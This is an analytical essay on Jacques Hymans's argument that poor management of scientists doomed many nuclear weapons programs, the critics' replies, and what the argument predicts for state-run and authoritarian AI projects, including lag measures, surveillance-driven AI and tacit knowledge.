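# What nuclear weapons programs suggest about state-run and authoritarian AI projects

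## What did nuclear weapons programs show about managing scientists?

Seventeen states have made a dedicated effort to build nuclear weapons since 1942, and by 2012 ten had succeeded. Several of the states that failed had plenty of money, imported equipment and a ruler who badly wanted the bomb. Political scientists who studied these cases came to suspect that the programs failed because of how rulers and their deputies treated the scientists.

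That suspicion matters beyond nuclear history because governments now fund, and in some countries direct, work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date). Some people want governments to go further and run a national AGI project, a state-led program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across cognitive tasks. If rulers tend to spoil the technical projects they care about most, authoritarian governments may do worse at AI than their budgets would lead us to expect. But nuclear weapons programs may be a poor guide to AI. Judging either claim requires knowing what the nuclear evidence is and how strong it is.

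### Why did the bomb start taking longer?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, measured how long nuclear weapons programs lasted. He used an existing list of states whose leaders had decided to build a bomb, which left out those that only kept the option open. He timed each program from that decision until the first successful test, the arrival of working weapons in the rare state that never tested, or the point where the state gave up.

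All seven projects begun between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. The United States took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain and France six each, China nine, India ten and Israel fifteen. Of the ten projects begun from 1970 on, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, six had failed (Libya's after thirty-three years) and Iran's was still undecided. The three successes took about seventeen years on average, but South Africa took five, Pakistan eighteen and North Korea twenty-nine. Three times that far apart are weak evidence that projects became slower, so the fall in the success rate is the stronger part of the finding.

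Hymans says his data are open to question because he had to make judgment calls. He counted Yugoslavia because its president ordered a bomb in 1974, left out Argentina because his own earlier research found no weapons project there, and dated North Korea's success to 2009 because its 2006 test failed. Other scholars' lists differ in detail but show the same trend.

This is odd if building a bomb is an engineering problem. Secrets leak and equipment spreads, and the economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even fairly unindustrialized countries would have little trouble producing nuclear bombs. Hymans points out that most of the later projects started with years of research-reactor experience, which the Americans, Soviets and British had lacked. Leaders' determination doesn't explain why some projects were faster than others either. Pierre Mendès France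 decided in December 1954 that France would pursue a bomb, and although some of his successors tried to abandon the effort, France tested one in February 1960.

Money doesn't explain the failures either. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans finds that the states that failed were, on average, considerably richer per head at the start than the ones that succeeded. The strongest competing explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its inspections and export controls. But in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans argues that the treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began.

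### From the state to the laboratory

According to Hymans, most early nuclear weapons projects were in developed countries and most later ones were in developing countries. He thinks the difference that mattered was the quality of their bureaucracies.

He takes the two ends of his scale from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, officials follow stable rules that also restrain the ruler. A neopatrimonial state also has formal offices, but the ruler's personal power and favor decide what officials can do. Real states fall between the two and can move along the scale. Neopatrimonialism tends to go together with personalist rule, in which one leader holds the deciding power and no party, army or set of institutions can match him. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, explains in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear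 weapons* (2016) that personalist leaders weaken state institutions to concentrate power in their own hands.

The type of state affects how scientists are managed by making it easier or harder for leaders to interfere. A prime minister in a legal-rational state who wanted to tell physicists which method of enriching uranium to use would have to override officials who have the rules on their side and break with settled habits. A strongman in a neopatrimonial state faces no such obstacles. His bureaucracy practically expects him to step in, as Hymans puts it, and the more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle.

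Managers, in turn, grant or deny professional autonomy. In his reply to three reviews of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Hymans says this autonomy requires that scientists and technicians have ample resources, control their own work process, and feel committed to the project, most likely out of national pride. Scientists can have such autonomy under a dictator, and generous funding doesn't guarantee it.

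The last step in the argument is that autonomy makes a project more efficient, meaning that it succeeds sooner, if it succeeds at all. Building a bomb takes many specialists, who have to share awkward results and choose between technical routes on technical grounds. Some of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and by working with others. Threats and bribes will make these people obey but are less likely to make them candid, because a physicist who may go to prison over a failed test has a strong reason to hide it. So a ruler's enthusiasm for the bomb helps only where institutions are strong enough to turn it into support for the scientists, and elsewhere it can do harm.

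### Saddam's Iraq and Mao's China

Hymans tested the theory on two countries that at first seem to refute it. Iraq is commonly believed to have come within months of a bomb despite its dictator, and China built one remarkably fast even though it was poor and in turmoil under Mao Zedong.

Saddam Hussein was regularly dismissing and jailing officials and scientists even before Iraq had a weapons project. When the country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, objected to the jailing of a colleague, the regime detained him too. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor. Saddam then released Jafar, put him back in charge and committed himself to building a bomb. According to Hymans, the attack had hurt the scientists' national pride, and the work went well for a while.

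Hymans told Keck in a 2012 interview (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*) that Iraq's scientists never felt secure in their positions and split into warring factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. Under the theory, we would expect frightened people competing for a ruler's favor to falsify progress in this way, with reports or demonstrations that make a project look further along than it is.

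The worst management came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, dates his takeover of the program to May 1987. Kamel dropped the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, which the program had worked on for years, in favor of gas centrifuges, and he bought equipment on the black market so openly that foreign governments began to notice. He also made teams compete against one another and repeat work that others had finished. Hymans writes that Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the costly rotor cracked on its first test run.

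By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over ten years on its nuclear weapons program and had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Robert Kelley, a former inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the program a "spectacular failure." According to *Spinning in place*, the chapter on Iraq in Hymans (2012), inspectors were shocked to discover what Saddam had hidden from them, and American intelligence had missed more than half of the major installations. Hymans argues that the people working in these facilities were by then too exhausted, cynical and divided to build a bomb, even though the facilities were so large and well stocked that outsiders thought one was imminent.

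China decided to build a bomb in 1955 and exploded its first device in 1964, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and put expertise ahead of political reliability, which was unusual in Maoist China. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. He also had protection from senior leaders. In his reply to the reviewers, Hymans describes a long contest inside the regime between Mao's circle, which pushed the state toward personal rule, and a faction around President Liu Shaoqi that wanted regular administration. The bomb project advanced when Liu's faction was stronger and suffered when Mao's was.

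The timing makes this close to a natural experiment. After Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, politics took precedence over science, and the authorities sent nuclear specialists to work on pig farms. Hymans argues that if Nie had merely kept to his original schedule, China would have had no bomb when the upheaval started and probably none when it ended a decade later. The nuclear submarine project, which was unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, shows what might have happened. The comparison is suggestive, but the two projects differed in more than timing.

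### Foreign help in Yugoslavia and Argentina

Weak states can import equipment, training or people, but this may not make up for poor management. Hymans argues that well-managed projects gain a great deal from foreign help, while badly managed ones gain much less and may even be harmed by it.

In Hymans's account, training scientists abroad hurt Yugoslavia's chances of building a bomb. From the late 1940s President Josip Broz Tito backed a nuclear program with suspected military aims. From the 1950s many young Yugoslavs trained in leading North American and European laboratories under Atoms for Peace, the policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology. They learned useful physics, but according to Hymans they also learned that most of the world's top scientists loathed nuclear weapons and that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left, including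 several of Tito's original nuclear advisers. Among those who stayed, the physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against the bomb. When Tito ordered a weapon after India's 1974 test, the people who might have built one were abroad or unwilling, and the project died out.

This is a good account of why scientists leave but a weaker test of the theory, because a legal-rational state with low salaries could lose its physicists in the same way. Gaurav Kampani makes roughly this complaint in his review for the roundtable that McAllister and colleagues published. He adds that it is hard to tell whether the emigrants left because of their professional values or for better pay.

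Argentina shows the danger of recruiting foreign scientists. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón recruited scientists and engineers from Germany, and he put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge of a secret program to produce controlled nuclear fusion. Richter built a large laboratory on an island in the Andes. In 1951 Perón announced that the program had succeeded, but it soon became clear that Richter had misread his experiment. Argentina's own physicists could have warned Perón, but he had alienated them by backing Richter so completely. The head of the Argentine Physics Association said that from then on he would serve the president only as a member of Richter's firing squad.

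The Richter affair fits the theory less neatly than Hymans suggests. Richter had generous resources, control over his own work and, as far as anyone can tell, real enthusiasm, each an ingredient of professional autonomy. But he had no colleagues with the standing to check him, and Perón could not judge the work himself. This failure to vet Richter's work points to a different weakness in neopatrimonial states from the bullying that ruined Obeidi's centrifuge.

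### What the critics said

Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues' volume, accepts that respect for scientists makes projects efficient, but doubts that this respect depends on the type of state as reliably as Hymans claims. Stalin's Soviet Union, which Fuhrmann classes as neopatrimonial, built the bomb faster than any country except the United States. Mao's China, also neopatrimonial, respected its nuclear scientists for long enough to succeed. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses as a stand-in for legal-rational institutions, yet its project was the fastest.

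Hymans answers that institutions create strong tendencies but do not determine the outcome, so an exceptional manager like Nie can hold off a bad system for a time. He also stresses that his two types are ends of a spectrum, and that analysts need to judge where each state falls on it and which way it is moving. He follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in treating Soviet communism as a bureaucratic system that shared some features with the western European state. He also cites the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists kept their autonomy within the police state.

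These are fair answers, but they make the theory harder to test. If a dictatorship that succeeds can later be judged to have been partly legal-rational, the classification starts to depend on the result it is supposed to explain. The same worry applies to India. The index gives it about the same score as Yugoslavia, while Hymans, relying on country specialists, calls it a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions.

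Fuhrmann's review allows a rough check that does not depend on anyone's reading of the cases. It lists ten states with neopatrimonial tendencies, each scoring 0.5 or less on an index from -1 to 2. In Hymans's timelines, four of the ten got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), taking between sixteen and seventeen years on average. Five failed and Iran was undecided. Of the other seven states, six succeeded, taking between six and seven years on average, and South Korea gave up. The list omits the Soviet Union, though Fuhrmann calls it neopatrimonial in the same review, so the coding is loose. Counting it as neopatrimonial narrows the gap to fourteen years against seven. This gap fits the theory, but it rests on seventeen cases, and the two groups also differ in industry, allies and the decade when they started.

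Hymans himself says he puts little stock in the index, which he calls very crude. In his reply, he also corrected the correlation between the index and project efficiency from 0.77, the figure in the book, to -0.57. The relationship is still statistically significant but a good deal weaker. The index accounts for about a third of the variation in efficiency between projects, rather than about 59 percent.

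Fuhrmann's other objection is that Hymans dismissed rival explanations too early. The speed of the American project is hard to explain without the world war, and Brazil may have slowed down because it came to need a bomb less. Hymans replies that he looked only at states already committed to building a bomb, to hold the leaders' commitment roughly constant, and that strong commitment has mixed effects anyway, as Mao's did.

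Kampani disputes the Iraqi case, the strongest in Hymans's book. In his reading, Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they made little progress. He blames Jafar, an authoritarian manager who restricted contact between groups and insisted on his preferred design for the electromagnetic process over the proven one. Kampani also thinks Hymans neglected Iraq's shortage of technical manpower and its weak industry. The same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, and Kampani asks how it could have done so if it was unfit to run a nuclear program. Eurozine's *Saddam Hussein's armourers* also complicates Hymans's argument by describing an Iraqi arms industry that recognized competence and productivity, and in which Hussein Kamel himself was a key figure.

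Hymans concedes part of this. He says that Saddam always controlled his nuclear scientists, but that political control became suffocating only after Kamel arrived. He welcomes comparing different technologies within one country but does not answer the point about Iraqi industry. Industry could well explain the pattern if missiles and nerve agents were easier for Iraq's factories and engineers to produce than enriched uranium.

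Later research has strengthened Kampani's side. Braut-Hegghammer, working from archives and interviews, concludes in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that scientists ran the Iraqi and Libyan programs most of the time without interference from the ruler. In 1985 the leading Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the date, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed Kamel's agency, and Saddam gave Kamel the program. In this account, Kamel's takeover was at least partly a response to failure, and the program was starting to make progress after the reorganization. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Documents are unlikely to settle this, but Hymans thinks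 the counterfactual rewrites too much history, since the invasion came from Saddam's own needs and personality, and since Saddam seemed by then to have given up on his scientists.

The two accounts agree that weak institutions hurt nuclear programs, but disagree about how. Hymans blames the ruler's freedom to interfere. Braut-Hegghammer and Kampani attribute much of the damage to the ruler's inability to judge the work. Braut-Hegghammer observed in Good Authority that Saddam realized his scientists were not telling him the whole story, but lacked the institutional capacity to audit them. A ruler can fix meddling by leaving the laboratory alone, but if he can't tell good work from bad, leaving it alone produces a case like Richter's island, or like Libya, where some of the nuclear staff skipped work because of the commute. Kampani notes that secrecy makes this problem worse by shutting out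 the people who could check the work.

Hymans says that his reviewers all accepted bad management as a key cause of the slowdown. This somewhat overstates their agreement with him, since Kampani wrote that the evidence does not really show that rulers' caprice caused the failures. Kampani's own explanation does include poor management, though by Jafar rather than Saddam, and Braut-Hegghammer's includes a state too weak to plan and review the work. Bad management is well supported as one cause of nuclear failure, but nobody has measured how much it matters compared with weak industry, outside pressure or a ruler's shifting priorities. Hymans agreed with Fuhrmann that researchers should try to measure this next. He said this would be difficult because he had placed each state on his scale by weighing many qualitative signs, a procedure that other researchers would find hard to repeat.

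## What would those findings predict for state-run AI?

Hymans and his critics disagree over whether rulers spoiled their nuclear programs mainly by meddling in them or by being unable to judge the work. On either account, a government that treats AI researchers as Saddam Hussein treated his physicists should get little for its money. That claim is too general to test, because it is easy to blame bad management once a project has disappointed. But the nuclear record supports five narrower predictions, each specific enough that evidence could count against it. They apply to government laboratories, proposed national AGI projects and state-directed firms, meaning companies whose owners, funding or technical choices a government largely determines, whatever their legal form.

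### Five predictions

Funding should achieve little when nothing protects researchers from interference. Iraq spent heavily and never built a bomb, while the scientists whom General Nie shielded built one even though China was poor. In an AI laboratory, interference could mean a minister choosing the model's design, timing its release for a national holiday, or replacing the chief scientist with a loyalist. If a laboratory subject to such interference still stayed within a few months of the best models for several years, that would count strongly against the prediction. The failure of a well-protected laboratory would be weaker evidence against it, because autonomy makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Analysts would need to record the interference before looking at the models, because knowing which laboratories succeeded could lead them to see protection there, as may have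 happened with the nuclear cases.

If the findings carry over to AI, managers who fear for their positions will falsify progress, as Iraq's scientists hid their delays. An AI laboratory could do this by training a model on the questions it will face in a test, or by presenting a renamed foreign model as its own. Private firms may do the same to impress investors, so checking the prediction requires comparing laboratories whose managers are insecure with laboratories whose managers are secure. When outsiders rerun the published tests, claims from the first group should hold up less often. If both groups' claims hold up equally often, the prediction is wrong. Outsiders can rerun tests most easily on open-weight models, because the developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use.

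Foreign help should mainly benefit projects that are already well run. In AI, this help could be chips, a foreign partner, experienced recruits or another developer's open-weight model. If a badly run project caught up soon after importing these things, that would be evidence against the prediction. But a laboratory that downloads a strong open-weight model and adjusts it has a good model within weeks, whether or not it could have built one, so the next model it trains from scratch is a fairer test.

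The findings predict that AI scientists with options abroad will leave, as Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists did. Higher pay abroad could also explain such departures, so the test has to compare researchers who could earn about the same at home or abroad. The prediction fails if these researchers stay, or return from abroad, while political control over their work tightens. A low departure rate would be weak evidence against the prediction if the state takes away passports.

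Finally, counts of equipment should overstate what a state can do, as they did in Iraq. In AI, the equivalent is compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. States under personalist rule should tend to rank lower by the quality of their best models than by compute. If they get as much out of each chip as other states do, this prediction is wrong and chip counts are a fair guide to what they can do.

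The two explanations of nuclear failure make different predictions about an AI laboratory whose ruler funds it generously and leaves it alone, but has nobody competent to check its work. If interference is the main danger, as Hymans thinks, the laboratory should do well. If the problem is instead that rulers cannot audit their scientists, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, it may drift for years, as Libya's program did. Auditing might be less of a problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, since public tests let even an ignorant ruler see where his model ranks.

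### Why AI is harder to score than the bomb

A nuclear program usually succeeds on a particular day. Some cases are unclear, such as North Korea after its failed first test, but observers can generally agree on whether a state has the bomb.

AI has no single event, like a nuclear test, that shows a program has succeeded. The best available measure is lag, which is how many months a state's best model trails the leading laboratories' first equally good one. If a model released in June matches what the leaders had the previous October, its lag is eight months. The lag depends on the test, so the same model might be four months behind in mathematics and fourteen behind in long programming tasks. A test that nearly every model passes shows no lag at all. Laboratories can also train for particular tests, so falsified progress would distort the measure used to judge the other predictions.

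AI projects also have to meet a standard that keeps rising. The bomb design China tested in 1964 would still have worked ten years later, but an AI laboratory that reaches the level its ruler ordered may find that the leading laboratories have passed it. One impressive release is therefore weak evidence that a state-run project is catching up. A better measure is whether its lag grows or shrinks over several years. Even a shrinking lag may have little to do with the state, because the leading laboratories might have slowed down or published their methods.

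The lag also depends on things other than management. A rich ruler can buy chips and pay salaries that a better-run but poorer state cannot afford. A large population contains more gifted students, so China would have an advantage over most countries under almost any government. The effects of sanctions and limited access to chips are harder to separate from the effects of management, because other governments restrict sales based partly on how a state behaves and who rules it. If Russia falls behind, either Hymans's theory or export controls could explain it.

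Comparing two authoritarian states helps a little. In *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, published in The Strategist in 2024, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang pointed out that the United Arab Emirates could buy advanced chips freely, while Western restrictions threatened to hold China back. But the two countries also differ in size, since China has more than a hundred times as many people. Too few states are trying to build frontier AI to separate these influences statistically, so most tests have to compare individual cases closely.

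### Must autocrats choose between control and innovation?

There is also a wider debate about whether autocracies can innovate at all. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes the older view, in which autocrats spend money on jobs and favors for their supporters instead of investing it, corrupt officials steal from education and research budgets, and censorship breaks up the networks through which ideas travel. Rulers then face what Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma." They can keep tight control and accept stagnation, or loosen it and risk losing power.

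This is probably not true of autocracies in general, since only some of them grow more slowly than democracies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that between 1961 and 2010, GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies and 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies, where a party or some other body limits the leader. In personalist autocracies it grew by 1.37 percent. A country that grows one percentage point faster for fifty years ends up with 64 percent more income than it otherwise would.

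Countries under personalist rule differ in many other ways, so Blattman and colleagues also compared countries with themselves before and after a change of regime. They controlled for worldwide shocks and each country's income in the previous four years, since regimes often change during a slump. They ran seven versions of this comparison, using six measures of how concentrated power was. In three versions, a move from democracy to personalist rule was associated with a statistically significant loss of about one percent of income per head in the first year. Two of those three used the same measure of personal power. In the other four versions, the difference between personalist and institutionalized autocracies was not significant, and in three of them it slightly favored the personalists. None of the seven showed a reliable difference between institutionalized autocracies and democracies.

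This is moderate evidence that personal power matters more than autocracy as such, which fits the contrast between neopatrimonial and legal-rational states. It has the same weakness as the nuclear studies, because the six measures of personalism are only weakly correlated (mostly around 0.2) and conflict on whether Mao's rule was personalist.

Blattman and colleagues expect a penalty because subordinates may tell a dictator what he wants to hear, and he may choose loyal people over competent ones. Both problems are familiar from accounts of Iraq, but the study measures neither. It measures private investment, schooling, riots and similar outcomes, and finds that personalist autocracies do worse on some of them, though which ones depends on the measure of personal power. By the measure that gave the largest penalty, personalist autocracies had lower productivity than institutionalized ones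 but about the same productivity as democracies. A ruler may also protect the project he cares about most, so it could go well even in a slow-growing economy.

The Chatham House piece argues that China's leaders escaped Huntington's choice through "smart authoritarianism." They kept firm political control but invested in education, let scientists and students join research networks abroad, and tolerated private firms and increasingly strong universities under party oversight. They had less need to ban unwelcome information outright because they made it slow to load or buried it under other material. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, overtaking France, Germany and Japan. The piece accepts that China has an aging population, heavy debts and firms competing for shrinking profits, and that critics see little productivity gain from this innovation.

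China's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that autocracies can't innovate. It fits much better with Hymans, who also thinks that a dictatorship can do well when it gives scientists room to work. But the smart authoritarianism argument is circular if we call an autocracy smart because it innovates. To test it, we have to judge the ruler's restraint separately, for instance by whether scientists can travel and whether private firms make their own technical decisions. It also matters whether the restraint lasts. Blattman and colleagues name Xi Jinping, along with Vladimir Putin, as a ruler who has systematically removed institutional checks. If smart authoritarianism depends on leaders restraining themselves, China may be moving away from it, and based on the nuclear record, its AI work should eventually suffer.

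### Do state demand and data give autocracies an edge?

Zhang goes further and argues that authoritarian rule can be an advantage in AI. Surveillance creates a market for the technology, and security agencies hold data that firms can train on. Governments that want AI to develop enforce privacy and copyright law loosely. They can also direct money through state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds. Her main example outside China is Falcon, an open language model from a state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023, Falcon matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures.

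Some cross-country evidence supports this. The political scientist Fernando Filgueiras compared 30 developing countries using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, a researcher scores from zero to one how fully each country belongs to categories such as "authoritarian" and "successful at AI," then looks for combinations of conditions that go with success. He found that the authoritarian countries did better at AI development. The method suits a few dozen cases, but it doesn't estimate the size of an effect. Few developing countries are trying to train frontier models, so doing well among them is different from catching up with the leading laboratories.

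The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines facial recognition in China. It links 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports, to 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. It also adds data on the software that 7,837 such firms had registered with the government.

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether local governments buy the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so they repeated the analysis with only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather at times when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

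The technology also seems to have curbed protests. Weather that usually brings protesters out had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by a quarter, or by half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

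The effect on firms matters most for the debate about innovation. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Roughly half the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of public body. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that competitors without contracts suffered.

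This is good evidence that serving an autocrat's police doesn't necessarily crowd out commercial work, but weaker evidence about frontier AI. Registered products measure output, and Beraja and colleagues say most of them are small inventions. They studied only facial-recognition firms, so they can't tell whether the contracts drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. They also don't claim that repression is the main source of China's success in the field.

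Some researchers also doubt the finding about control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising even as surveillance has spread. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which compares places with more and less of the technology, because dissent could rise everywhere but rise less where there is more surveillance. Still, it should lower our confidence that AI gives autocrats as much security as they hope for.

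### From facial recognition to general-purpose models

In an earlier version of the study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) name two conditions under which autocracy and innovation strengthen each other. The technology has to add to the ruler's power, and the ruler's demand for it has to stimulate innovation in other uses too. Facial recognition meets both conditions unusually well. Firms need images of enormous numbers of people, which the police have. In 2018 one police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system covering at least 30 million individuals. A firm that learns from such data can sell a better product to shops.

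General-purpose language models meet the first condition only in part. They can help censors read and sort what people write, but they can also answer questions that a ruler wants to suppress. The second condition looks doubtful. Language models learn mainly from text, and police records are a poor substitute. A frontier model also needs far more compute than a city police contract is likely to pay for. Of the advantages Zhang lists, state money and loose copyright enforcement probably matter more for language models than surveillance does. But the evidence from facial recognition doesn't measure the effect of copyright enforcement, and the failed nuclear programs had plenty of money.

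So the results on facial recognition mostly don't carry over, though they weaken the claim that authoritarian demand always stifles innovation. They also provide little evidence about whether officials harm the AI projects they run, because the police in the study were customers. They ordered a system and the firm worked out how to build it, whereas Hussein Kamel chose the method for his engineers. An autocracy whose purchases help AI firms innovate could easily still manage its own AI projects badly.

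## Does frontier AI need the organization that the bomb needed?

A meddling or ignorant ruler does more damage to a project that needs more organization. Building a bomb took a lot of organizational capacity, meaning the ability to recruit, coordinate and judge many specialists on one difficult technical task. If frontier AI takes less, the nuclear record makes state-run AI projects look more likely to fail than they are.

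### Comparing the two jobs

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, consisted mostly of heavy industry. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, it cost $1.89 billion through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. About 84 percent of this went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where plants produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein counts 125,310 employees at the peak, of whom a couple of thousand at most were at Los Alamos. Because turnover was high, he thinks nearly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

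A frontier model also depends on heavy industry, but the laboratory can buy most of what it needs from other companies, which make the chips and often run the data centers and supply the power. The laboratory itself starts by collecting text, code and images and filtering out the junk. It also designs the model, as Los Alamos designed the bomb. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the collected material. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing a computer program, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Evaluation, the closest equivalent to a test explosion, then measures what the model can do.

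*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several frontier models, hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. These figures include experiments as well as the final training run, and they spread the price of the hardware over its working life. Excluding employees' equity, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33 percent. The split may have changed since 2024, and the comparison with Los Alamos is rough because its 4 percent covers a whole laboratory, not just salaries. Still, AI laboratories seem to spend a much larger part of their budgets on experts than the bomb project did. Their managers have to choose, keep and trust those experts, but they don't have to organize a hundred thousand builders and plant operators.

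AI has caught up with the bomb in total spending. Levin and Maas (2020) calculate in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when they wrote. They thought only a few of the richest governments could put that much into AI, but several technology companies now invest more than that each year, largely in data centers.

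The Manhattan Project took three years. A final training run usually lasts weeks or months, but a laboratory that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep training new models, so it can't rely on a single intensive effort like the wartime project.

The state of the science also affects how much a large organization can achieve. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina note that the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Writing around 2019, they thought AI lacked comparably settled principles. Levin and Maas make a related point about a problem's "surface area," meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. Extra money and staff do little for a problem with a small surface area. These are still reasonable grounds for doubting a government that promises AGI by a fixed date, but weaker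 grounds for doubting one that wants to match an existing model, because the leading laboratories have already shown how to divide that work.

### What the blueprints left out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." Riding a bicycle is an everyday example. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they observe that we don't teach children to ride by giving them long lists of instructions.

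MacKenzie's coauthored 1995 study of weapons design, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes how badly the physicists underestimated the work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered around 3,000. The physicists had understood the basic principle, but turning it into a working device required metals, explosives and electrical parts that nobody had needed before.

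Later programs had American documents and still found the work hard. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain had more than twenty people at Los Alamos during the war, but its own bomb took another five years by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dating. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which the Pakistanis then spent several years learning to build.

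MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer simulations left out important physics, so their work depended on judgment that took perhaps ten years to acquire. One had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

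Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The designers had a reason to stress judgment, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and they acquired their judgment through testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favored a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge either. They also admit that nearly every program had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests still failed embarrassingly. But it had deliberately tried a new kind of design, so those failures are weak evidence of how hard copying would have been.

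The historian Michael Aaron Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program, but it makes early failures more common and the whole effort slower and more expensive. His conclusion fits the record well.

### Do AI laboratories have tacit knowledge?

AI developers also rely on knowledge that their papers leave out. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists tacit knowledge, along with training data and training methods, among the things that outsiders might want from a laboratory, and describes it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. Its example is a 2022 summary by Phuong and Hutter of know-how about the transformer, the design behind most language models. But since Phuong and Hutter could write this knowledge down, it was only unwritten,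 not hard to put into words. Much of what sets leading laboratories apart may also be just unwritten or secret, and could spread quickly if someone published it or changed jobs.

Some of the skill needed to train a large AI model resembles the weapons designers' judgment. Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. A newcomer can learn from the log what the engineers did, but it takes experience to judge whether a strange reading is temporary or an early sign that the run will fail.

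The high salaries that AI laboratories pay experienced people are further indirect evidence that papers and public code are not enough to build frontier AI. But they may also reflect raw ability, or a company's wish to keep someone away from its competitors.

A task can come to need less tacit knowledge over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but today laboratories buy a machine. Similarly, public AI software now handles many steps that once needed a specialist. This helps followers more than leaders. A state-run laboratory can match the frontier of a few years ago largely with standard tools, but the newest methods will still depend on people who have tried them.

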